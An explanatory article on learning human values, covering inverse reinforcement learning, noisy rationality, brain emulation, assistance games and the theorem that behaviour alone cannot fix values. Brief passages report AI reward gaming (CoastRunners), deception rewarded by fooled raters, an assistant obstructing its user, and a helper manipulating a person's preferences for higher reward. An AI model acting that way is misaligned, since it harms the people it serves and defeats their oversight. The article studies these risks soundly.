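# Learning human values from brain emulations and from cooperation with people

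## What it means to learn a person's values from evidence

Value learning means using evidence to infer what a person values, so that a machine can act on those values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) splits the problem into two steps, since an AI system has to learn human values before it can act on them. Most of the work comes from machine learning, but it also draws on economics, where the study of revealed preference infers people's preferences from their choices. Researchers have proposed two sources of evidence. One is an emulation of the person's brain, a computer model detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one for a human being. The other is the living person, whom the machine watches, questions and helps, and who can correct it. Researchers usually model this second approach mathematically as an assistance game, in which the person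 and the machine share one goal that only the person knows.

The alternative to learning values from evidence is to write them down. Programmers often do this with hand-made rules that score outcomes, and these go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles, without ever finishing the course. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that rules that look well defined at the start can also fail later, when circumstances change or when the machine optimises too hard.

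Written rules for people have the same weakness. Sotala gives the example of American landowners, who traditionally controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes came into use, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. A machine applying the old rule would have counted every transcontinental flight as a series of trespasses. Sotala uses the case to argue that a record of people's preferences, without the reasons behind them, would have been no more help than the rule itself, so a machine has to infer those reasons too.

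A machine could instead copy the person's behavior, which works well for some tasks. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that learning her goal is often preferable when the machine must outperform her or work in surroundings where nobody has watched her act.

### The decision model

Suppose a household assistant makes breakfast for Marta. It is Friday, she is in a hurry, and there are only enough eggs for one batch of pancakes.

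The *state* is everything that affects the next choice: the day, how rushed the cook is, and the eggs on hand. An *action* is something the cook can do in that state, such as making pancakes or porridge. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every state, including states that never occur. Marta's *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, with higher numbers for what she prefers. Suppose hurried pancakes on Friday are worth 3 to her, leisurely pancakes on Saturday 6, and porridge 2 on either day.

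The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward t mornings away is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, pancakes on Friday and porridge on Saturday are worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Porridge first and pancakes second are worth 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, so the assistant should save the eggs for Saturday. If Marta cared so little about tomorrow that γ was below 0.25, the assistant should make the pancakes on Friday instead.

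*Regret* is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. The regret of policy π in state s is V\*(s) − V^π(s), the total discounted reward under the best policy minus the total under π. An assistant that cooks the pancakes on Friday incurs a regret of 7.4 − 4.8 = 2.6. This figure depends on Marta's true rewards, whatever the assistant believes them to be, so some errors about her tastes cause no regret because they never change what she gets to eat.

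### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out the usual version of the problem, in which an observer sees a policy that someone has computed from an unknown reward function and tries to recover a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. To do this, the observer has to assume something about how people choose their actions based on what they want.

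The earliest work assumed that they do it perfectly. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the field soon moved to a softer assumption, noisy rationality (also Boltzmann rationality), under which people usually choose well and sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

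P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

If Marta's choice between porridge and toast on a weekday doesn't affect tomorrow, Q is just the reward. Porridge is worth 2 to her and toast is worth 1. With β = 1, she chooses porridge with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. With β = 3, the probability is about 95 per cent.

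The assistant can also use the formula in reverse, to infer Marta's preference from her choices. If it knows that β is 1 and that she prefers one of the two breakfasts by 1 unit, but has no idea which, each porridge morning multiplies the odds that she prefers porridge by e (roughly 2.7), and each toast morning divides them by e. After one porridge morning the assistant is 73 per cent confident that she prefers porridge. After seven porridge mornings and three of toast, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Much of the formula's appeal is that the assistant can still learn her preference when some of her choices are mistakes, as the three toast mornings would be if she prefers porridge.

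If β is unknown, Marta's choices don't reveal how strong her preference is. Suppose she takes porridge over toast on 73 mornings out of 100. This fixes only the product of β and the gap in value, at about 1. A careful Marta with a mild preference (β = 2, gap 0.5) and a careless Marta with a strong one (β = 0.5, gap 2) would produce the same record. The difference doesn't matter when the assistant is choosing between porridge and toast, but it does when the assistant must weigh porridge instead of toast against something whose value it already knows, such as ten more minutes of sleep at 1 unit. The careful Marta would prefer the sleep, and the careless one the porridge. An assistant that overestimates β will underestimate the strength of her preference, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference.

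Language models learn from people in much the same one-step setting. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes this setting with a prompt as the state, a completion as the action, and pairs of completions, one preferable to the other, as the evidence. Many different reward functions fit the same set of pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) observes that here too the designer has to assume a model of how people form preferences, whether or not anyone states it.

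The assumption has some theoretical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation in which the formula describes the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort, set by β, into finding out which actions are most rewarding. Researchers have used it to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements. The same paper mentions a problem with irrelevant alternatives, which it connects with work by Debreu in 1960. For example, if Marta can have her porridge in a blue bowl or a white one, and these count as two options beside the toast, then with β = 1 the predicted share of porridge rises from 73 to 84 per cent, even though nothing she cares about has changed.

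A more serious worry is that human error is often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion, inconsistency over time, forgetfulness and false beliefs, none of which behaves like random noise. To someone using the formula, a mistake repeated every day looks like a preference. People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, while a recommendation system is already drawing conclusions from the early choices.

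### Emulations, connectomes and imitation models

The proposal to use a brain as evidence depends on a technology that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*. It would involve scanning a particular brain and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at a suitable level of detail. Because brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic, an emulation can't be expected to match the original exactly from moment to moment, but it succeeds if it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

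Their levels of success range from a parts list and a complete scan, through a model that shows generic brain activity such as sleep and waking, to an "individual brain emulation" that keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Learning Marta's values requires something close to that last level, because a model of a typical human brain might well have common desires, such as wanting breakfast, but it wouldn't reflect her values in particular.

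A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Unlike an emulation, it does not run by itself. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy, the standard way of making these maps, captures little about which chemical messengers a cell uses or which receptors sit at a synapse. These help determine how strongly one cell drives another. Recordings of neural activity can supply some of this information, but without them a modeller has to guess many parameters from anatomy alone.

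An imitation model learns to predict what a person says or does without a brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

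*Fidelity* is how closely an emulation or other model matches the person in the respects that matter for a given use. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation, and stress that a model can meet them and still be inaccurate. Fidelity also depends on the use. An emulation that left out hunger hormones might name the same favourite breakfast as Marta but predict poorly when she wants it.

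### Too little data, ambiguous data and a wrong model

An attempt to learn Marta's values can fail because there is too little evidence. If we have seen her choose porridge on only one morning, there is still a 27 per cent chance that she prefers toast. We can reduce this uncertainty by observing her on more mornings.

Observing more mornings does not help when two reward functions predict the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one answer, or only answers whose differences don't matter. Suppose porridge is both tasty and the quickest thing in Marta's kitchen, and she eats it every day. She may love porridge, or she may hate cooking. As long as she makes her own breakfast, she will choose porridge either way, so an assistant that stocks her cupboard doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Skalse and Abate define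 an ambiguity as acceptable for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. But once the assistant takes over the cooking and speed no longer matters to Marta, the two explanations may call for different breakfasts, and even a lifetime of past mornings would not show which explanation is right.

*Misspecification* is a false assumption, built into the inference, about how the person decides. Extra data can then make the inference worse. Suppose Marta prefers toast by 1 unit, but the oats are in front of the bread, and half asleep she takes them on 60 mornings out of 100. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 multiplies the odds as before and gets e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, that she prefers porridge.

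Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with more treats anyway. An observer who reads every choice as a preference would conclude that they want fewer treats. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality can lead a machine so far astray that it would do better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. The same study found that even a rough model of the right kind of irrationality did significantly better. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) remarks that a model that cannot explain what people do when their reward is known has no chance of recovering the reward from what they do. Testing models on cases where the reward is known can therefore catch some bad ones early.

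For an emulation, the corresponding fault is low fidelity, which a researcher can detect by comparing the emulation's predictions with recordings from the brain or with the person's conduct. Such comparisons can't establish which of Marta's choices were mistakes, because the right assumption and the wrong one may both predict her conduct perfectly.

### Asking and decoding

There are two ways to use an emulation of Marta, and they run into different trouble.

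The first is to ask the emulation. A machine runs it, describes the options and takes the answer. If fidelity is high, this is the answer Marta would have given, or one she might well have given on another day. It would have the same blind spots as an answer from Marta in person. For example, she may not have noticed that porridge bores her. The machine mainly needs evidence that the copy is good enough. It does not need a theory of how Marta's brain produces the answer, and possibly nobody would have one. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment, but comparatively little understanding of what the larger structures are for.

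Decoding means extracting the reward function itself, so that the machine can serve Marta better than she would serve herself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers it a wide open problem to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, even given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfect emulation could in principle supply such a table, because one could restart it repeatedly and run it through every situation. But a perfectly accurate model of Marta only lets the machine do exactly what she would do, slips included. To do better, the machine must identify which of her actions are slips, and the usual standard of judging models by their accuracy doesn't help with that. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable *planner*, their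 term for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy.

An emulation offers more than behaviour. *Learning human preferences*, a post on the kinds of access one might have to an agent, uses "black-box" for knowledge of the agent's full input-output behaviour. Someone with an emulation can also examine the processes that produce that behaviour. This may rule out many of the values the person might have, though it is unclear whether it would leave only one possibility. Sotala draws on research that finds distinct neural processes for wanting something and for liking it, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. If a scan of Marta's brain showed strong wanting but weak liking for the third cup of coffee, someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should pour it.

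## The case for learning values by working with a person

An assistant that only watches Marta make her own breakfast can't tell whether she loves porridge or hates cooking. An assistant that works alongside her can find out by making both porridge and toast and seeing which she chooses when neither requires any effort from her. It can also ask. And if Marta knows that the assistant is trying to learn, she can make her choices easier to interpret.

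*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical theory. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, included Stuart Russell, who later argued that the theory could form the core of a solution to controlling machines much more capable than people. If a robot treats a mistaken hand-written reward as final, its owner's complaints give it no information about how to succeed. The theory instead gives the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, and leaves it uncertain what that reward is. Whatever the person does is then evidence about how to succeed, so the robot does better by watching, asking and accepting correction.

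Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also starts from an unknown reward, but it has two flaws as a way of making machines helpful. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that sees someone get coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The second, harder flaw is that the standard method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, and someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. If she wanted the robot to take over, she would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. The robot might ask what a button is for, or make a few bad cups under her guidance. The standard method can't represent this kind of teaching because it assumes that the person only performs the task and the robot only observes.

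*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also compares assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can be fooled, so the method can reward deception. It also gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant, because raters judge each answer separately. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on what the person really wants, so pleasing her with a misleading answer doesn't raise it. This advantage holds in theory, but in practice someone training such a machine still needs a way to compute the true score.

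### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- S, the states of the world, which both players see
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one
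- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ
- γ, the discount factor

At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A pair of policies, one for each player, is best if it maximises the expected value of

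Σ γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)

θ can be anything that encodes the goal. For Marta's assistant it might be a few numbers that describe her tastes, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant it could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

Because the players share one reward, the person teaches and the robot learns whenever doing so raises the total, without either being instructed to. Economists study a related problem between employers and employees, but employees have their own desires, while the robot in this game goes wrong only because it lacks information. A shared reward does not suit every kind of help. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) model a coach and a learner as players with different rewards, since the learner wants to perform well now and the coach wants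 her to perform well later without help.

### From two players to one

Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to plan for everything the other may have seen, and general methods take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because only θ is private, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker.

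A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot its instructions and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible value of θ. The person looks up her θ in the rule and acts. The coordinator sees her action and lowers the probability of any θ for which the rule prescribed something else. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of one agent acting without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

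The robot therefore does not need to remember the whole history. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief, which is the probability it assigns to each θ.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among rules and each rule assigns an action to every value of θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at every step. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the solution, but they think the solution might help in training people to be better teachers.

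If a designer fixes a model of how the person behaves, the person becomes part of the robot's environment. Finding the robot's best response is then also a POMDP, but without the huge set of rules. Fern and colleagues had proposed a model of this kind in 2014. It is more practical, but it leaves out the person's incentive to teach.

### Paperclips and staples

A two-move game in the 2016 paper shows why teaching can be useful. A person makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. A robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts out considering every value of θ equally likely.

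Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she considers only her own move, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is below one half. Since the value of any output is linear in θ, the robot should act as though θ were the average of the values it still considers possible, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. They are actually worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, and her own two staples bring the pair's total to 46.92.

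If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, and the pair earns 51. Her own move earns 0.02 less, but the robot's earns 4.1 more.

| She makes | Value of her move | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 45.08 |

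Making one of each is the best choice when 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's three replies remain the best ones even when it knows that the person teaches this way, so neither player has a reason to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that when a robot expects expert behaviour, a person can sometimes do better by not behaving like an expert.

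The proof shows that such cases exist, and in this one most of the gain comes from a narrow range of θ. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total by only about 0.27, from a base of 69.

The paper's experiment tested the idea in a larger setting, with simulated people. In the first half of each game a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot's learning program watched. In the second half the robot started from a random position and drove itself. The reward at each point was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the map, and only the person knew the weights. One version of the person collected as much reward as possible. The other chose a path τ to maximise

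φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path picks up, and φ_θ is the amounts the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The number η sets how much reward the person will give up to be understood. In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teacher visits both good areas.

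Over 500 random sets of weights, the robot had significantly lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, both with 3 features and with 10. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the person's reliability to be somewhere between random and perfect. If it treated her moves as random, it learned nothing from them, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell many sets of weights apart because they predicted the same path. All of these results depend on the teacher knowing how the robot draws its conclusions. The simulated person knew this, but a real one might not.

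### Teaching and interpretation

The robot in the grid experiment assumed it was watching an expert, even when it was watching a teacher. If it knew the person was trying to teach, it could learn more from the same actions. Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues developed this idea as "pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment". Dhruv Malik and colleagues (2018) worked on a more efficient way to compute solutions. These early studies used very small games, with about ten or fewer possible goals.

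Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, explain that the person acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions partly to inform the robot. The robot interprets those actions *pragmatically*, assuming that she chose them to inform it. Each policy depends on the other, so a solution is a pair of policies that match. Later methods find such solutions with exponentially less computation than the basic reduction, but they remain too slow to run while a robot is operating.

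The main result of the July 2026 paper is that a single round of this reasoning is enough in some games. Its example is a small building task in which two blocks are already stacked and the robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

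Consider first a literal robot, which assumes that she builds as if she were alone. She places a block at the side. Someone who wants the low shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time, because either block is a correct next step. If the robot began with probability b that she wants the low shape, its probability is now

2b / (1 + b)

Starting from 0.2, this comes to one third. The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, which completes the same wrong structure. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the low shape cannot get it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes.

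Now suppose she anticipates how the literal robot will respond and allows for occasional mistakes. If she wants the tall shape, she does better to place her block on top, since that leaves the robot less uncertain. If she wants the low shape, she still places the block at the side. A robot that can follow this reasoning will infer the low shape from a side block and the tall shape from a top block, so it can complete the right shape whichever one it originally thought more likely.

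Signalling takes her no extra steps, because each signal is also a correct building step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own signal of this kind, the resulting policies do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm for checking whether a game qualifies takes about as much computation as solving the game with the goal known. They use "corrigible" to mean that the person can always steer the robot to the goal she wants, whatever it believed beforehand. This is narrower than a willingness to be switched off, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others modelled separately in the off-switch game.

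The proof assumes a very capable person. She expects a literal-minded robot, works out its likely response and, in the limit that the theorem describes, never makes a mistake. The result weakens quickly if she makes mistakes. Suppose the starting belief is again 0.2 and she plans for a literal robot whose own β is 1. If her β is also 1, the paper's formulas imply that a side block from her raises the interpreting robot's belief in the low shape to only about 0.31, so it still builds the wrong shape. If her β is 5, the belief reaches about 0.71. The authors tested the method by computing such cases, without human participants. Researchers disagree about how well such a robot would cope with someone who isn't trying to teach.

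### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

A person and a machine might also develop a shared understanding through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another July 2026 paper co-written by Russell, studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person has a preference θ, which may change from one round to the next. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

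The paper measures success by *assistance regret*. This compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

α × (total of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (total that the pair earned)

The factor α lowers the standard of comparison. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and give one learning algorithm for the person and one for the assistant that keep the regret from growing faster than about T^(3/4). Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, that bound is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 0.01 per round after 100 million. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of plan through a string of actions, the regret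 grows only with the square root of T. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on that rate.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent either, unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is wrong. Suppose the person has k actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant can attach one response to each signal, so the pair has to find the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which the limit is 1 − 1/e.

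The person's algorithm calculates a plan for both players from her past preferences, follows her part of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm records which responses have earned the most reward after each of her actions, and adapts quickly when the pattern changes. It needs to know very little about the game beyond its own actions and the rewards it sees.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions about the person. She must know exactly what she prefers in every round and follow the prescribed algorithm, which nobody does when choosing breakfast. Her preferences may change over time, but not in response to the assistant's actions. If an adversary could choose them in response to earlier play, the guarantee would fail. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show, for example, that with three possible preferences and two signals, the pair could lose at least one sixth of a point per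 round, however long they practised. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, as if Marta's assistant received an accurate score for every breakfast it served. The robot's policy in the 2016 game does not use this information.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Researchers had been able to solve only toy versions of assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft, a computer game where players place and break blocks, and an assistant helps without being told what the house should look like. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, each of ten possible types. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players gain 1 point for each correct action and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

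PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might benefit from stopping the person so that it could do the work itself. The best version of PPO built about 7 per cent of the house.

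AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires knowing the result and value of each move, which here depend on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's next action and the type of block that belongs in each position, and uses those predictions in its search. Working with the same simulated person as PPO, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced her block actions from 200 to 158.

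The choice of model for the simulated person also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared their actions with those of several models. Models that assumed near-optimal building, including one that approximated noisy rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise used an imitation model to guide a search for good moves. It completed 91 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for real people.

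Laidlaw and colleagues then trained AssistanceZero with this model of the person and compared it with two other assistants. One predicted what the person would do next and acted when its confidence was high, much like autocomplete. The other had extra training to imitate a skilled human helper, which is the first stage of the usual method for building chatbots.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
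|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and they then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned several useful habits from the game itself, without separate training. For instance, when it had built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

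This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal while helping with it, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the methods behind current chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it's hard to rate a single step such as moving left, and their imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help. They also fixed the model of the person before training the assistant, so they did not test whether people would adapt their behaviour to teach it.

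The hidden goal in the experiment was also unusually clear. Each participant had a blueprint of the house, so there was a correct answer and the participant knew it. Marta may have no such plan for how she wants to live, so an assistant would have to learn from someone who is partly unsure what she wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same approach to train language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a written description of a task would replace θ. One language model would play the user, and another would check at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that talked the user into accepting a bad answer would still get a low score from the checker. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. The proposal is only an outline, and its success would again depend on how closely the simulated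 user resembled real people.

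## The case that behaviour cannot settle what a person values

The Minecraft assistant could learn from its human partner because its designers had first given it a model of how people build. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a machine could learn from behaviour alone, without such a model. They prove that the machine could learn nothing about what a person values, even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation.

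### One choice and three explanations

Suppose Marta takes cake over fruit whenever a café offers both. She may like cake better and choose what she likes. She may like fruit better and choose exactly wrongly every time. Or she may care about neither, and her hand goes to the cake by reflex. If each dessert is worth between −1 and 1 to her, the three explanations look like this:

| Explanation | Worth of cake | Worth of fruit | What she takes | What a helper should serve | Regret if the helper serves cake |
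|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake, chooses well | 1 | −1 | Cake | Cake | 0 |
| Likes fruit, chooses exactly wrongly | −1 | 1 | Cake | Fruit | 2 |
| Likes neither, acts by reflex | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either | 0 |

All three explanations predict the same choice every time, so watching Marta choose cake again doesn't help to tell them apart. But the right way to help her depends on which one is true. If she acts by reflex, the helper might do best to skip dessert and spend the time on something she does care about.

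Most people would dismiss the second explanation as absurd. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people, since the record of desserts fits that explanation perfectly. Looking at more of Marta's behaviour doesn't help. She may pay extra for cake, smile as she eats it and tell her friends she loves it, but these are also actions, and someone who gets everything exactly wrong would do the same with a dessert she dislikes.

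### The theorem

The theorem uses the decision model of states, actions and rewards, with every reward between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of deciding would behave exactly as she does.

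Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. This is the reflex explanation again, and it shows that Marta's behaviour doesn't rule out any set of values.

They also prove a converse. For any planner that is capable of producing the observed policy, there is some reward function that makes it do so. A machine can therefore start from almost any theory of how Marta decides, find values to match, and never meet a choice that contradicts it. (How precisely a *correct* theory would determine her values is a separate question.)

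A cautious helper might look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever Marta wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can achieve. For any policy π that the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Reg(π, R) is the regret of following π when the true reward function is R. The right-hand side is half the regret of the worst possible policy under the least favourable reward function. With Marta's desserts, the worst possible regret is 2. A helper that always serves cake could have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dessert Marta prefers, and no other probability of serving cake has a better worst case. The bound means that behaviour alone can't rule out a helper doing this badly, but it doesn't predict that one will.

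The theorem assumes that the machine already knows Marta's complete policy and how the world responds to her actions. Running even a perfect emulation of her brain through every situation would yield only that policy, so the theorem also applies to a brain emulation used only as a source of behaviour.

### When the helper can change the behaviour

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the helper can influence the person. Suppose Marta buys a cake after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Her behaviour fits two explanations: the advertisement may have made her want the cake, or it may have led her to act against values that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret according to that reward function.

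A helper may override someone even if it thinks the first account is unlikely. Suppose it gives a 1 per cent chance that Marta truly values whatever someone has manipulated her into wanting, and a 99 per cent chance that her original values still count. Leaving her alone is worth 10 on both accounts. Giving her a craving that is very easy to satisfy is worth 9 by her original values and 200 by the new ones. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the helper manipulates her.

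If Marta sometimes makes mistakes, a helper that can control her behaviour has a reason to do so even when it is certain about her values, because a version of her that never made mistakes would score higher. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include self-determination, which might count against such control.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That ought to favour a Marta who likes cake over a Marta who likes fruit and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They find three pairs that fit any policy π and are about as simple as any explanation can be. They call these pairs degenerate:

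- **The indifferent pair.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- **The greedy pair.** In each state, the reward is 1 for the action the person actually takes and 0 for any other. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **The anti-greedy pair.** The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

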